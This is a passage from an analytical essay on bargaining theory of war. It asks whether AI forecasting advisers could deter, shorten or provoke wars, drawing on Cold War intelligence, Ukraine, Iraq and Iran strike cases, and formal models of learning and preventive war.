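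Historians dispute whether the war scare came close to causing a war, and whether the warning system contributed much to it. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020), which uses archives from across the former Soviet bloc, finds that the system was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and argues that Soviet leaders never thought the exercise was cover for an attack. In July 1981, the KGB's head, Yuri Andropov, told his East German counterpart that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". According to the Board, however, he had told a KGB conference that May that an American first strike was possible.

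The two statements are compatible, since a leader may prepare for an attack he considers unlikely. The accounts of the system are harder to reconcile. The Board relied heavily on American and British officials and on intelligence sources such as the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky, so Miles's archival evidence is a good reason to doubt that the computer model drove Soviet decisions in 1983. It casts less doubt on the cycle of alarming reports, which did not require a working computer. By mid-1984, KGB officers in both London and Moscow sensed that the demands for such reports were becoming a ritual.

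### The warning before the invasion of Ukraine

In late 2021, satellites showed Russian forces gathering near Ukraine. Early and Gartzke wrote in January 2022 that the lack of surprise "could give Putin pause", because Russia would need a larger and riskier invasion to win. They also warned that satellites could show what Russia was doing but not why.

The United States and Britain publicly warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, in several instances predicting how, when and where Russia would attack. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022. In a later article for 360info, Early and Gartzke write that the warnings forced Russian commanders to adjust their plans. Many observers thought that President Putin was bluffing, because Russia had not tried to hide the possibility of an invasion and had used it to press demands on NATO. The same troops would have been visible whether or not he was bluffing,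 so seeing them could not show which was true.

Taking away surprise deters only some attackers. Suppose a prize is worth 1, and an attacker can get half of it by agreement or fight for all of it. The attacker loses 0.1 by fighting, and surprise raises its chance of winning by 0.1. If it puts its chance at 0.65 with surprise, it expects 0.55 from war and attacks. Without surprise it expects 0.45, so it accepts the agreement. A more confident attacker that puts its chance at 0.8 with surprise expects 0.7 from war, or 0.6 without surprise, so it attacks either way.

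Satellites could reduce the number of wars overall and still fail to prevent Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, perhaps because the warnings told the world about plans that Russian leaders already knew. To change their decision, a forecast would probably have had to convince them that the war would go worse than they expected or have more severe consequences. Western governments threatened severe sanctions, but Russia invaded anyway.

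The information was useful even though it didn't deter the invasion. According to CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, commercial satellite images helped build public support for Ukraine, inform its military planning and counter Russian misinformation. One failure also doesn't show that warnings never work, because a warning that prevents an attack can look like a false alarm.

### Why the results differed

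| Case | Open or secret? | What did the tool reveal? | Who had the information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance satellites | Increasingly open | Forces and preparations | One side at first, then both superpowers |
| Missile gap | Secret, then partly public | Number of missiles | The United States, which later announced its superiority |
| Soviet model | Secret | Relative strength, which the KGB treated as a sign of danger | The Soviet Union and some of its allies |
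| Warning about Ukraine | Public | Preparations and the planned attack | Everyone, though many doubted the forecast |

The tools worked best for measuring forces and worst when analysts used those measurements to infer intentions. Their correct forecast of the attack on Ukraine was an exception, but it could not give the attacker a reason to stop.

Openness mattered because a rival can respond only to what it knows. Satellites can deter an attacker because it expects the defender to see the attack. The Soviet model could not reassure or deter American officials, and they could not correct its errors because they didn't know its inputs. If a government keeps an AI adviser's forecasts secret, the adviser is likely to have the same drawback, even if it uses satellite images that both sides can see.

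Sharing information was hardest when one side stood to gain much more from it. In 1955, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and allow flights over each other's territory. Khrushchev refused. The KGB could already learn a good deal about the United States, so the arrangement would have helped the Americans more. Once both countries had satellites, the imbalance was smaller. Their 1972 agreement to limit nuclear arms, SALT I, allowed each side to check the other's compliance by "national technical means", which both understood to include satellites. It also banned concealment that would impede the checks.

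## Could better forecasts shorten a war already under way?

An accurate forecast might shorten a war already under way if the two sides are fighting because they disagree about who is stronger. If both believed the forecast, they could resolve that disagreement with fewer battles. The forecast would help much less if one side kept fighting because it expected the other to break any settlement.

### Learning by fighting

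In the bargaining theory, a war that began because of private information should end once the two sides have learned enough about each other. They can learn from battles, which show how strong each side is, and from the offers each side makes or refuses. A government that refuses a reasonable offer and accepts another month of losses shows that it is resolute or confident of winning.

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, compares what each side learns from battles with what it learns from negotiations. A weak army can't fake victories for long, but luck and confusion make any single battle hard to interpret. In negotiations, a weak government can copy the demands of a strong one. Under Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful once both sides roughly agree on how likely each outcome is. They could therefore settle while the outcome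 was still uncertain, for example if both gave A a 60 per cent chance of victory.

In Slantchev's model, A and B take turns making offers, and each refusal leads to a battle. A moves up one position if it wins the battle and down one if it loses. It wins the war at position 10 and loses it at position 0. The numbers below come from Slantchev's 2006 correction to the paper. A starts at position 6. It wins any battle with probability 0.75 if B is weak and 0.15 if B is strong, and it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that B is strong.

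Suppose A makes the first offer. It can ask for 0.32 of the prize, which either kind of B would accept, or for 0.35, which only a weak B would accept. Asking for 0.35 brings A 0.34 on average, more than the safe 0.32, so A takes the risk. If B refuses, A knows that B is strong, and they fight one battle and then settle.

If B makes the first offer, a weak B could propose terms that A would accept, but this would reveal its weakness and leave it with 0.26. It does better to demand the whole prize, as a strong B would, and fight a battle it will probably lose when A refuses. A will then offer it 0.60 or 0.66, depending on the result, which is worth 0.56 to the weak B after allowing for the delay and the losses from fighting. Because both kinds of B make the same demand, A learns nothing from it. A learns a little from the battle. Its estimate of the chance that B is strong falls from 10 to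 2 per cent if A wins and rises to 27 per cent if A loses. A then learns which kind of B it faces from B's answer to its next offer.

A forecaster that both sides trusted could identify whether B is weak or strong at the start and end the war without a battle. A strong B would welcome the forecast, but a weak B would have good reason to dispute it, because being identified as weak would cut its payoff from 0.56 to 0.26.

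Slantchev concludes that negotiation reveals more than fighting. The original proof contained an error, and in the corrected version a strong B finds it harder to prove its strength with an extreme demand, but Slantchev maintains that the paper's conclusions still hold. In this example, though, only B's refusals are informative, and they are convincing because they lead to another battle.

### Why learning can take years

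Governments can exchange offers within hours, so it is puzzling that they would ever take years to learn about each other. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, find that the time needed depends on what the two sides don't know. In their model, one side makes all the offers and the other has private information. The table shows some of their examples, counting only cases in which war occurs.

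| What A doesn't know about B | How often A makes offers | Average length of war | Longest possible war | Wars that end in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its cost of fighting | Monthly | 2 months | 3 months | 84% |
| Its cost of fighting | Daily | 3 days or less | 3 days | 99% |
| Its cost, and whether its chance of winning a fight to the finish is 49% or 51% | Daily | 3 months | 7 months | 73% |
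| Its cost, and whether that chance is 25% or 75% | Monthly | 1 year | 5 years | 3% |
| Whether it can be defeated at all | Monthly | 3.4 years | 8.7 years | 69% |

When A is unsure only of B's cost of fighting, any deal that a resolute B would accept is also better for A than more fighting. A therefore improves its offers quickly, and the war ends almost as soon as it starts. *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (Powell 2004) has a similar result for uncertainty about costs.

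Doubt about B's strength slows this down, because A may regret a deal once it learns whether B is weak or strong. In an earlier example, A would win with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.3 against a strong one, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Suppose A asks for 0.6. A strong B refuses, since it won't let A have more than 0.4. A weak B expects only 0.1 from war, so it would rather keep 0.4. But if it accepts, A will realise that B is weak, expect 0.7 from war and go back to fighting. A weak B foresees this and refuses too. For the same reasons, both types of B refuse every demand between 0.4 and 0.7.

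Fearon and Jin find that when either side can abandon a deal in this way, A may stop making serious offers. The war then goes on until A has learned from the fighting that B is probably strong, at which point A suddenly makes an offer that B is certain to accept. In many real wars, too, the two sides fight for a long time over incompatible aims, with little change in their demands, before they turn abruptly to serious talks.

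A state at war can be very slow to learn from the fighting how strong its enemy is. Suppose A thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that B is weak. A weak B would collapse after three years on average, and a strong B can't be defeated. If B is still fighting after three years, the chance that it is weak has fallen only to about 52 per cent. After six years it is about 29 per cent.

In this model, wars are short when the only uncertainty is about a rival's cost of fighting, so an AI adviser that measured only that cost would shorten a war very little. An adviser that measured the rival's strength could shorten a war by years, but it would have to estimate how long the rival could supply its forces as well as how large they are.

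### What a forecaster would have to supply

To replace battles, a forecaster would have to predict how the war would go if it continued, including the chance of each outcome and the likely losses. Both sides would also have to believe the prediction. If only one side believes it, an accurate forecast can prolong the war.

Suppose both sides put A's chance of winning at 0.5, and further fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Then a new forecast correctly puts A's chance at 0.75.

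| Who believes the forecast? | Least that A will accept | Most that B will let A have | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Both sides | 0.65 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Only A | 0.65 | 0.60 | No |
| Only B | 0.40 | 0.85 | Yes |

The forecast blocks a deal only when the side it favours believes it and the other side doesn't. This is also the most likely kind of disagreement, because a government readily accepts good news about its own prospects, while its enemy has good reason to suspect a forecast that implies it should give up more.

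B's suspicion would be reasonable if A owned the forecaster, because A could publish only favourable forecasts or feed the system false figures. A battle's outcome is harder to dismiss than a forecast, because a government that has lost a city can't claim that the enemy fabricated the defeat. A neutral forecaster would avoid the charge of serving one side, but it would need secret data from both, and each would worry that its data might reach the enemy.

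A forecaster can build a track record more quickly during a war than during a crisis. It could publish weekly predictions about 20 sectors of a front, and after ten weeks both sides would have 200 results to check. Those results would be correlated, since a breakthrough in one sector affects the next, so they would be weaker evidence than 200 independent cases. A forecaster that accurately predicts next week's front line may also be wrong about the end of the war.

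### Fey's objection to convergence

Many scholars argue that battles reduce uncertainty and that less uncertainty brings peace closer. Fey disputes both claims. Suppose state A is 75 per cent sure that state B is weak, and would win a battle with probability 0.8 against a weak B and 0.6 against a strong one. If A loses, its confidence that B is weak drops to 60 per cent, so A has learned something true about the war but is less certain of B's strength.

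Even when news reduces uncertainty, it also changes what A demands, which is why a single report could raise the risk of war in the earlier example. In Fey's model, if the two sides' combined costs of war are less than about 12% of the prize's value, there is at least a one in six chance that five reports will leave the risk of war higher than no reports would. This can also happen if each battle weakens the loser, but for a narrower range of costs.

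In a version of Fey's model with two offers and a battle between them, a weak B never accepts the first offer, even to avoid having the battle expose its weakness. A knows that only the weakest kinds of B would want to settle then, so it demands more than any kind of B will accept.

Fey's objection is about what happens before the two sides reach agreement, since enough reports would still bring peace. This matters for an AI adviser because a government at war would receive forecasts one at a time and might act on the first few.

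### Wars that information alone can't end

Powell notes that Fearon doubted private information could explain long civil wars, because after a few years both sides usually understand each other's abilities, tactics and resolve. Yet of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Powell considers commitment problems a more promising explanation.

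*Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) applies this idea to wars between states. The fear of decline that can start a war doesn't go away when the two sides learn how strong they are today. It lasts until the declining country has either lost or won a large enough victory to prevent its rival's rise. The country it attacks may conclude that the attacker is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement, and so may refuse to negotiate with the enemy's government at all, as the Allies did in the Second World War.

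However, commitment problems don't fully explain how wars end. Fearon observes in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* that if they were the only cause, wars would end only in military defeat or when something made an agreement enforceable, such as intervention by an outside power. Yet most wars between states end in negotiated settlements. A war may therefore involve both a commitment problem, which limits the possible deals, and uncertainty, which delays the choice among them.

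Leaders may also fight on to stay in power. Suppose a leader would lose power after any settlement that concedes territory but keep it after a victory. The leader may prefer to continue even if an AI adviser estimates the chance of victory at 10 per cent.

The same forecast might change the public's mind. Weisiger argues that such a leader depends on knowing more than the citizens do, and can continue the war only while the claim that it serves the country remains plausible. A public forecast that citizens trusted could shorten the war by weakening that claim, even if the leader ignored the forecast. A government that controlled the news could try to keep it from citizens.

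### Do wars end when the two sides have learned enough?

Weisiger tested these ideas on 103 wars from the past two centuries. Half lasted four months or less, and 28 ended in conquest. Weisiger used the change in the two sides' relative power before the war as a measure of commitment problems. The statistical model gives these predictions for wars that are typical in other respects.

| | Small shift in power before the war | Large shift in power before the war |
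|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
| Wars lasting more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Time to a settlement | Typically about 3 months | Less than a quarter settle within 2 years |
| Wars with more than 100,000 battle deaths | Well under 1% | About 10% |

The result held up when Weisiger changed the measures, the list of wars and the statistical method, although it weakened without controls for factors such as terrain. It suggests that information often helps least in the worst wars. But a rapid shift in power may also leave both sides unsure how strong the rising state has become. In Fearon and Jin's model, this uncertainty can itself cause a war lasting several years, so it may account for some of the effect that Weisiger attributes to distrust.

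Learning during a war also appears to affect how long it lasts. Wars with more intense fighting were shorter in Weisiger's data, as one would expect if governments learn from battles. *Learning from the Battlefield* (2016), which uses data on when each country's battle deaths occurred, finds that settlement becomes more likely as fighting accumulates, and that countries are more willing to make concessions when their battlefield results get worse. Short bursts of intense fighting have no such effect. This fits the idea that governments need sustained evidence before they change their minds, and a single alarming forecast may not persuade them either.

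Sometimes a government learns only by changing its leader. The same study finds that new leaders with no political ties to the person who started the war are more likely to take power when the war is going badly, and more likely to end it. This was especially true in autocracies. The evidence on leaders who cling to a losing war is weaker. The political scientist Hein Goemans had argued that leaders of partly democratic states are the most reluctant to settle, but Weisiger found that these leaders behaved much like full autocrats. Wars were shorter when the losing side was more democratic.

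Other tests have given mixed results. Fey cites Kristopher Ramsay's study of individual battles, which found little support for a link between their outcomes and the end of wars. Kaplow and Gartzke, however, found preliminary evidence that less uncertainty means less conflict. Fey's explanation is that battles bring some settlements closer and delay others, so their average effect could be close to zero.

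The closest parallel to a neutral forecaster may be an international organisation that gives both sides information. *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration*, by Shannon, Morey and Boehmke, found that between 1950 and 2000, organisations designed to ease commitment problems shortened disputes, while those that could reduce gaps in information did not. Most such disputes fall short of war, and an AI system might provide better information than these organisations did. Still, the finding is a reason not to expect a shared forecast to end a conflict without some means of enforcing the settlement.

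### What negotiators' words reveal

AI could also help by searching what the two sides say in talks for room to compromise, though research on past negotiations suggests that this would be difficult. *Painful Words* (Min 2022) used machine learning and other methods to compare every negotiation transcript from the Korean War with daily reports of military operations. Min argues that negotiators become obstinate when the fighting is fierce and indecisive, because they want to show resolve. A forecast would be most useful at those times, but the negotiators' words would then be a poor guide to what they would accept.

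Some governments negotiate with no intention of making peace. *Talking to Fight* reports that outside pressure for peace makes talks more frequent whether or not the two sides want to stop fighting. A clear trend on the battlefield makes the talks more likely to be sincere. According to *Talking While Fighting* (Min 2020), talks during wars have become more common since 1945 but much less predictive of the war's end. Min told UCLA that when talks fail, the fighting that follows tends to favour the country that was the target of the war.

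An AI mediator that proposed a compromise every day could therefore produce more talks without bringing peace closer. A credible forecast of the battlefield might do more to end the war, if it let both sides see a trend that they would otherwise recognize only after another year of fighting.

### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine will have lasted five years in February 2027 if no settlement comes first. Few wars between states last that long. Powell reports that of 78 such wars that began and ended between 1816 and 1985, 13 lasted at least three years and six lasted at least five.

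Uncertainty about each side's strength explains the early stages of the war in Ukraine well. Russia's failure to take Kyiv in the spring of 2022 and the small gains of Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive should have corrected both sides' optimism. If the war had depended only on those mistakes, the two sides should then have moved closer to a deal. Some uncertainty would have remained, because new weapons, foreign aid and recruitment kept changing the balance.

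Distrust explains the later years of the war better. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and in 2014 it seized Crimea. Ukraine has reason to fear that Russia would use a ceasefire to prepare another attack, so it has sought security guarantees from other countries. Ukraine would still have this fear even if both governments accepted the same forecast of the front line.

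Ukraine may also be unsure how much of the country Russia ultimately wants. *Slow to Learn* models a war in which one side doesn't know how much of its territory the other wants to conquer, and finds that fighting doesn't fully reveal the answer, though it would in the usual models. Russia might fight in much the same way for years whether its aims were limited or unlimited.

The explanations reinforce each other, so the war's length can't be divided among them. A government that distrusts its enemy will want more defensible territory before it stops fighting, and its hopes of winning that territory depend on its estimate of the enemy's strength. A shared forecast could narrow the dispute over territory. Ukraine would gain more from knowing whether Russia would attack again after a settlement, but the answer depends on decisions Russia's leaders may not have made yet.

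## When does foreseeing a rival's rise lead to a preventive attack?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. It can be rational even when neither side hides anything, because a rising state can't guarantee that it will stay generous once it is strong. An accurate forecast of a rival's rise can therefore lead to war, though a forecast can also prevent war by showing that the rise isn't coming or matters less than feared.

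### War with nothing hidden

Suppose two rivals, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1 in each of four periods, or 4 in all. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, and fighting reduces each side's total by 0.2. A would win a war now with probability 0.6, so war now is worth 0.6 × 4 − 0.2 = 2.2 to A and 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 = 1.4 to B. Both know that A's chance of winning will fall to 0.2 after the first period.

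Once that happens, B can expect 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.2 from fighting over the last three periods. It won't accept less, which leaves A at most 0.8 of the remaining 3. Even if B gives up the whole prize in the first period, the best deal that can hold is worth only 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to A. War is worth 2.2 to A, so A attacks.

Both sides would have preferred a deal that gave A 2.4 and B 1.6. But B would have to get its 1.6 in the last three periods, when it could get 2.2 by fighting, so A knows that B would break the deal.

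| A's chance of winning after the first period | What B can then get by fighting | A's best deal | War now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (no fall) | 1.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | Peace |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.2 | Peace |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | A attacks |

If there is no fall, B's best time to fight is the first period, when war is worth 1.4 to it, so A can't get more than 2.6.

Under Powell's general condition, war follows when what the rising side can get by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total value of the prize minus what the two sides could get by fighting now, here 4 − 2.2 − 1.4 = 0.4. In this example, A attacks if its chance will fall below one third. A fall to 0.2 raises what B can get from 1.4 to 2.2, an increase of 0.8, so A attacks. A fall to 0.4 raises it by only 0.2, so peace holds.

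How fast A's chance falls matters as well as how far. If it fell in three steps, to 0.5, then 0.35, then 0.2, B could never get more than 1.4 by fighting, and a deal worth 2.6 to A would hold.

When the dispute has no end date and both sides are patient, a fairly small shift in power can lead to a preventive attack. In Powell's version of this case, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the declining side fights if its chance of winning is about to drop suddenly and permanently by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, and about 43 points if it would destroy 30 per cent.

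B also has reason to fear its own rise, because it gets 1.4 if A attacks but at least 1.6 if it stops growing when A's chance reaches 0.4. A forecast that both sides could see might persuade B to accept a limit, provided B couldn't lift the limit later.

### When the rise is uncertain

Now suppose that B knows whether A's chance will fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.6, but A doesn't. If A thinks a fall has probability f, waiting is worth at most

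1.8f + 2.6(1 − f) = 2.6 − 0.8f

to A. This is less than 2.2, the value of war, whenever f is above one half.

A forecast that raises A's estimate from 0.3 to 0.9 therefore starts a war, and a forecast that lowers it from 0.6 to 0.1 prevents a war, though both may be good forecasts. In the earlier gamble over B's resolve, a perfect forecaster removed the danger of war because A could then make an offer that B would accept. Here, A would learn only whether it has a reason to attack.

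A must also judge how much the rise would matter. If A is right that B is getting stronger but expects a fall to 0.2 when the true figure is 0.4, it will attack even though a deal would have been better. An AI adviser would cause this mistake if it predicted B's new weapon perfectly but exaggerated the weapon's effect.

### Secret arming and the Iraq War

Power can shift because of economic growth, which a government can't easily stop, or because a state decides to arm. In Debs and Monteiro's model, described earlier, a rival that can see a decision to arm can deter it by threatening a preventive attack.

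Suppose that A's chance falls only if B arms, and that arming lowers B's payoff by 0.2. If A can see B arming, it attacks before the weapons are ready, and B ends up with 1.4 − 0.2 = 1.2. B does better not to arm, so there is no war.

If A can't see whether B is arming, B would get 2.2 − 0.2 = 2.0 by arming and escaping attack. But if A always attacked, B would have no reason to arm, and A would then have no reason to attack. In the stable outcome, B arms half the time and A attacks three quarters of the time, so half of A's attacks come when B has built nothing. As in the earlier arming example, B gains nothing from secrecy.

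Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to strike a state that isn't arming. In the example, B arms just often enough to leave A undecided about attacking. If war became so easy for A that a 25 per cent chance that B was arming was enough to justify an attack, B would arm only a quarter of the time, and three attacks in four would hit B when it had no new weapons.

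They apply this to the 2003 US invasion of Iraq. In an October 2002 estimate, US intelligence analysts judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. United Nations inspectors reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of this, and the United States invaded later that month. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991.

A search that finds nothing reassures a government only if the government trusts the search. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its rival has a programme. If inspectors would find a real programme 60 per cent of the time, their failure to find one should lower A's estimate to 38 per cent, and A does not attack. If A thinks they would find it only 20 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to just 55 per cent and A still attacks. Similarly, if an AI system searched satellite images and trade records and found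 nothing, that would do little to reassure governments until they knew how often the system missed things.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, offers a different explanation of the Iraq War. Coe, who had worked in the US defence community, thought existing theories didn't match what policy advisers in Washington were discussing before the invasion. In Coe's account, the arms needed to maintain peace can leave both sides worse off than war would. Powell describes a similar mechanism, in which the long-run cost of deterring a rival exceeds the expected cost of eliminating the threat.

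In the example, suppose A must spend 0.15 every period on forces to contain B. Peace is then worth at most 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.0 to A, so A attacks even if A is certain that B isn't rising.

Better intelligence about Iraq's weapons could have prevented the invasion if Debs and Monteiro are right, but if Coe is right, it would have helped only by letting the United States contain Iraq with smaller forces. The inspectors' findings don't show which explanation is correct, because American leaders would have invaded either if they distrusted the search or if they had grown tired of containment.

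### Watching a nuclear programme

A government can usually watch a rival for some time before deciding whether to attack. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that monitors a rival's nuclear programme with imperfect information. Unless the two reach a deal, the state waits and attacks when the programme seems close to success.

In the two-stage version, B must complete a first stage before it can try to finish a weapon. In each period, A may learn which stage B has reached. If A learns that B is in the final stage, it attacks. If A learns nothing, it still grows more suspicious, because B has had more time to make progress.

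The table applies a formula from the paper's appendix to two illustrative programmes. In the first, B has a 20 per cent chance each year of completing the first stage, and then a 10 per cent chance each year of finishing a weapon. In the second, the chances are 10 per cent for the first stage and then 20 per cent for the weapon.

| Years since A last knew B was in the first stage | A's estimate that B is in the final stage, if that stage is slow | The same estimate if the final stage is fast |
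|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% |
| 4 | 52% | 23% |
| 10 | 80% | 36% |
| Eventually | Close to 100% | 44% |

The second estimate stays below one half because a programme that had reached a fast final stage would probably have produced a weapon already, and under the model's assumptions A would have noticed it.

If A attacks once its estimate passes one half, it attacks the slow programme after four years without news. In 48 per cent of such attacks, B is still in the first stage. But if A learns in the third year that B is still in that stage, its estimate drops to zero and the crisis passes, until another long period without news brings it back. Bas and Coe show that surprise successes, recurring crises and mistaken wars can all result from chance in when the programme advances and when the other state learns of its progress.

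Better monitoring makes mistaken attacks rarer. If A has a 20 per cent chance each year of learning B's stage, it has a 41 per cent chance of going four years without learning it. If the yearly chance is 50 per cent, this falls to 6 per cent.

However, Bas and Coe find that better monitoring can encourage a state to seek nuclear weapons. This could happen if its rival would attack at the first sign of a programme when poorly informed, but would wait when better informed. If A waits until it sees B in the final stage, the slow one in the table, B may finish a weapon before A sees that it has reached that stage. Another formula in the appendix gives the chance of this happening.

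| A's yearly chance of learning B's stage | B gets the weapon | A attacks first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 64% |
| 50% | 18% | 82% |
| 90% | 11% | 89% |

An early attack would leave B with no chance of getting a weapon, so B has more reason to start building one if A waits. Better monitoring therefore does harm when it makes A confident enough to wait. After that, further improvements lower B's chance of success.

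Delaying the programme can have the same perverse effect. If A had a 50 per cent chance each year of learning the programme's stage, and sabotage halved B's yearly chance of finishing a weapon, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance that B finished before A noticed. A might accept that risk, although it would have attacked a faster programme.

Every programme in the table ends in either a weapon or an attack, so waiting doesn't bring peace by itself, but it does leave time for a deal. However, in an earlier version of the model, described in Coe's dissertation, a state may reject a deal today because it expects a better one after its programme has advanced. Some states may invest in their programmes partly to get that better deal. An AI adviser that quickly revealed a state's progress to its rival could increase this incentive, because a state can't bargain with progress that its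 rival doesn't know about.

Contrary to earlier studies, Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most real confrontations of this kind developed and ended. If Bas and Coe are right, changes in the quality of estimates should affect what governments do.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have attacked nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. That count predates the recent strikes on Iran. Most of the attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

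| Type of case | Examples |
|---|---|
| Attack during a wider war | Allied attacks on German-controlled heavy water in Norway, 1942–44; Iran on Iraq's Osiraq reactor, 1980; Iraq on Iran's Bushehr plant, from 1984; United States on Iraq, 1991 |
| Attack outside a full-scale war | Israel on Osiraq, 1981; United States on Iraq, 1993, and with Britain, 1998; Israel on a Syrian reactor, 2007 |
| Attack considered but not made | United States on China, early 1960s; Egypt on Israel, 1967; Soviet Union on South Africa, 1970s; India on Pakistan, several times in the 1980s; Pakistan on India, 1984; United States on North Korea, 1994 |

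States have also considered attacking rivals that already had the bomb, as the Soviet Union did with China in 1969. The list can't show how often a nuclear programme leads to an attack, because it leaves out programmes that nobody thought of attacking and those that governments never began because they feared attack.

Fuhrmann finds that attacks are more likely when the two states have fought before and when the target is authoritarian. Israel attacked Iraq's programme but not Algeria's, partly because it had never fought a major war with Algeria. A government deciding whether to attack therefore has to predict both its rival's technical progress and what the rival would do with the weapon.

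A state that foresees a rival's rise may overestimate the danger. Fuhrmann cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that states with nuclear weapons were no more successful at blackmail than states without them. In the early 1960s, American officials correctly foresaw that China would soon have the bomb, and considered attacking. They decided against it, partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe, and China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964.

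Inspections don't always reassure a rival. Osiraq was a civilian reactor under international safeguards when Israel bombed it. A single reactor can make medical isotopes or plutonium for a weapon, so knowing exactly what a state has built may not reveal what it intends to do.

Better intelligence can also make an attack more practical. In 1991, some Iraqi nuclear facilities escaped American bombing because the United States didn't know where they were or that they existed. An AI system that found such sites would remove one obstacle to a successful strike.

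A limited raid can look attractive even when a war would not. In the four-period example, a raid that delayed the fall in A's chance of winning by one period would raise A's best deal from 1.8 to 2.6. If carrying out the raid reduced A's payoff by 0.2, A would end up with 2.4, which is better than a full war. This depends on the raid actually causing the delay and on B not escalating.

### The strikes on Iran

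In June 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites, and the United States joined by bombing nuclear facilities. American intelligence agencies had judged that Iran was not building a weapon, according to PBS News' *America's spies say Iran wasn't building a nuclear weapon* (2025). Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran's supreme leader had not reauthorised the dormant weapons programme. President Trump dismissed the assessment. Before the attack, Israeli officials argued that Iran had advanced towards nuclear weapons.

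The case for a preventive attack depends on what a state could do later. A government could therefore accept the American judgement, given in Gabbard's testimony, that Iran wasn't building a weapon at the time, and still fear that it would one day build one too quickly for anyone to stop it.

The attack also made Iran harder to watch. Iran kept international inspectors out of the bombed sites, and by February 2026 they couldn't confirm the state of its uranium stockpile, though they had found no evidence that it was making a weapon. In Bas and Coe's model, a state grows more suspicious of a rival when it stops getting new information, even if nothing has changed.

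On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger war against Iran, which was still under way in early December. They gave several reasons, including Iran's missiles and a wish to change its government, so the war doesn't clearly show how leaders respond to nuclear estimates.

The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. In July, American intelligence assessed that his son and successor, Mojtaba, wanted a warhead that could fit on a long-range missile, according to Ynet's *Iran’s Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026), which cites *The New York Times*. Officials cautioned that much of the evidence about his views predated the war. If the assessment is right, the attack may have made an Iranian bomb more likely by bringing him to power. The *Times* noted that the assessment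 could provide further justification for escalation, which Trump was discussing with his officials that day.

It is unclear how much the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear program. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that Iran's main sites were badly damaged, but that it might still have had enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. Iran had moved centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to a fortified underground site called Pickaxe Mountain, and some American officials thought Iran wanted to put them beyond the reach of American strikes. Israel tracked the movement, which gave the attackers another target. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes new alarm about the site in September and repeated threats by Trump to attack it.

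American analysts also forecast the effects of the strikes, concluding in July that military action was unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). Forecasts like this could discourage a preventive attack even when the rival is rising, because they lower the expected value of fighting, but only if they reach the people who decide and oversee policy. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, report that intelligence sharing on Iran with Congress and across the government slowed during Trump's second term and at times stopped.

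### Fewer false alarms, more true ones

Suppose A now has a forecaster that gives either a 90 per cent or a 10 per cent chance that B will rise, and that both figures are accurate over many cases. The table below uses the earlier example, in which A attacks when it thinks a rise is more likely than not, and its percentages are shares of all cases.

| A's estimate before any forecast | Forecaster | A attacks a rising B | A attacks a B that isn't rising | A leaves a rising B alone |
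|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 30% | Good | 22.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | Perfect | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% | None | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 60% | Good | 56% | 6% | 4% |
| 60% | Perfect | 60% | 0% | 0% |

When A is suspicious enough to attack, the good forecaster prevents most attacks on a B that isn't rising but few attacks on a B that is. When A starts out calm, the forecaster creates a 25 per cent risk of war, and nine in ten of those attacks hit a B that is rising. B's average payoff then drops from 1.64 to 1.46, while A's rises from 2.36 to 2.44. A would want the forecaster in both situations, but B would want A to have it only if A would attack anyway.

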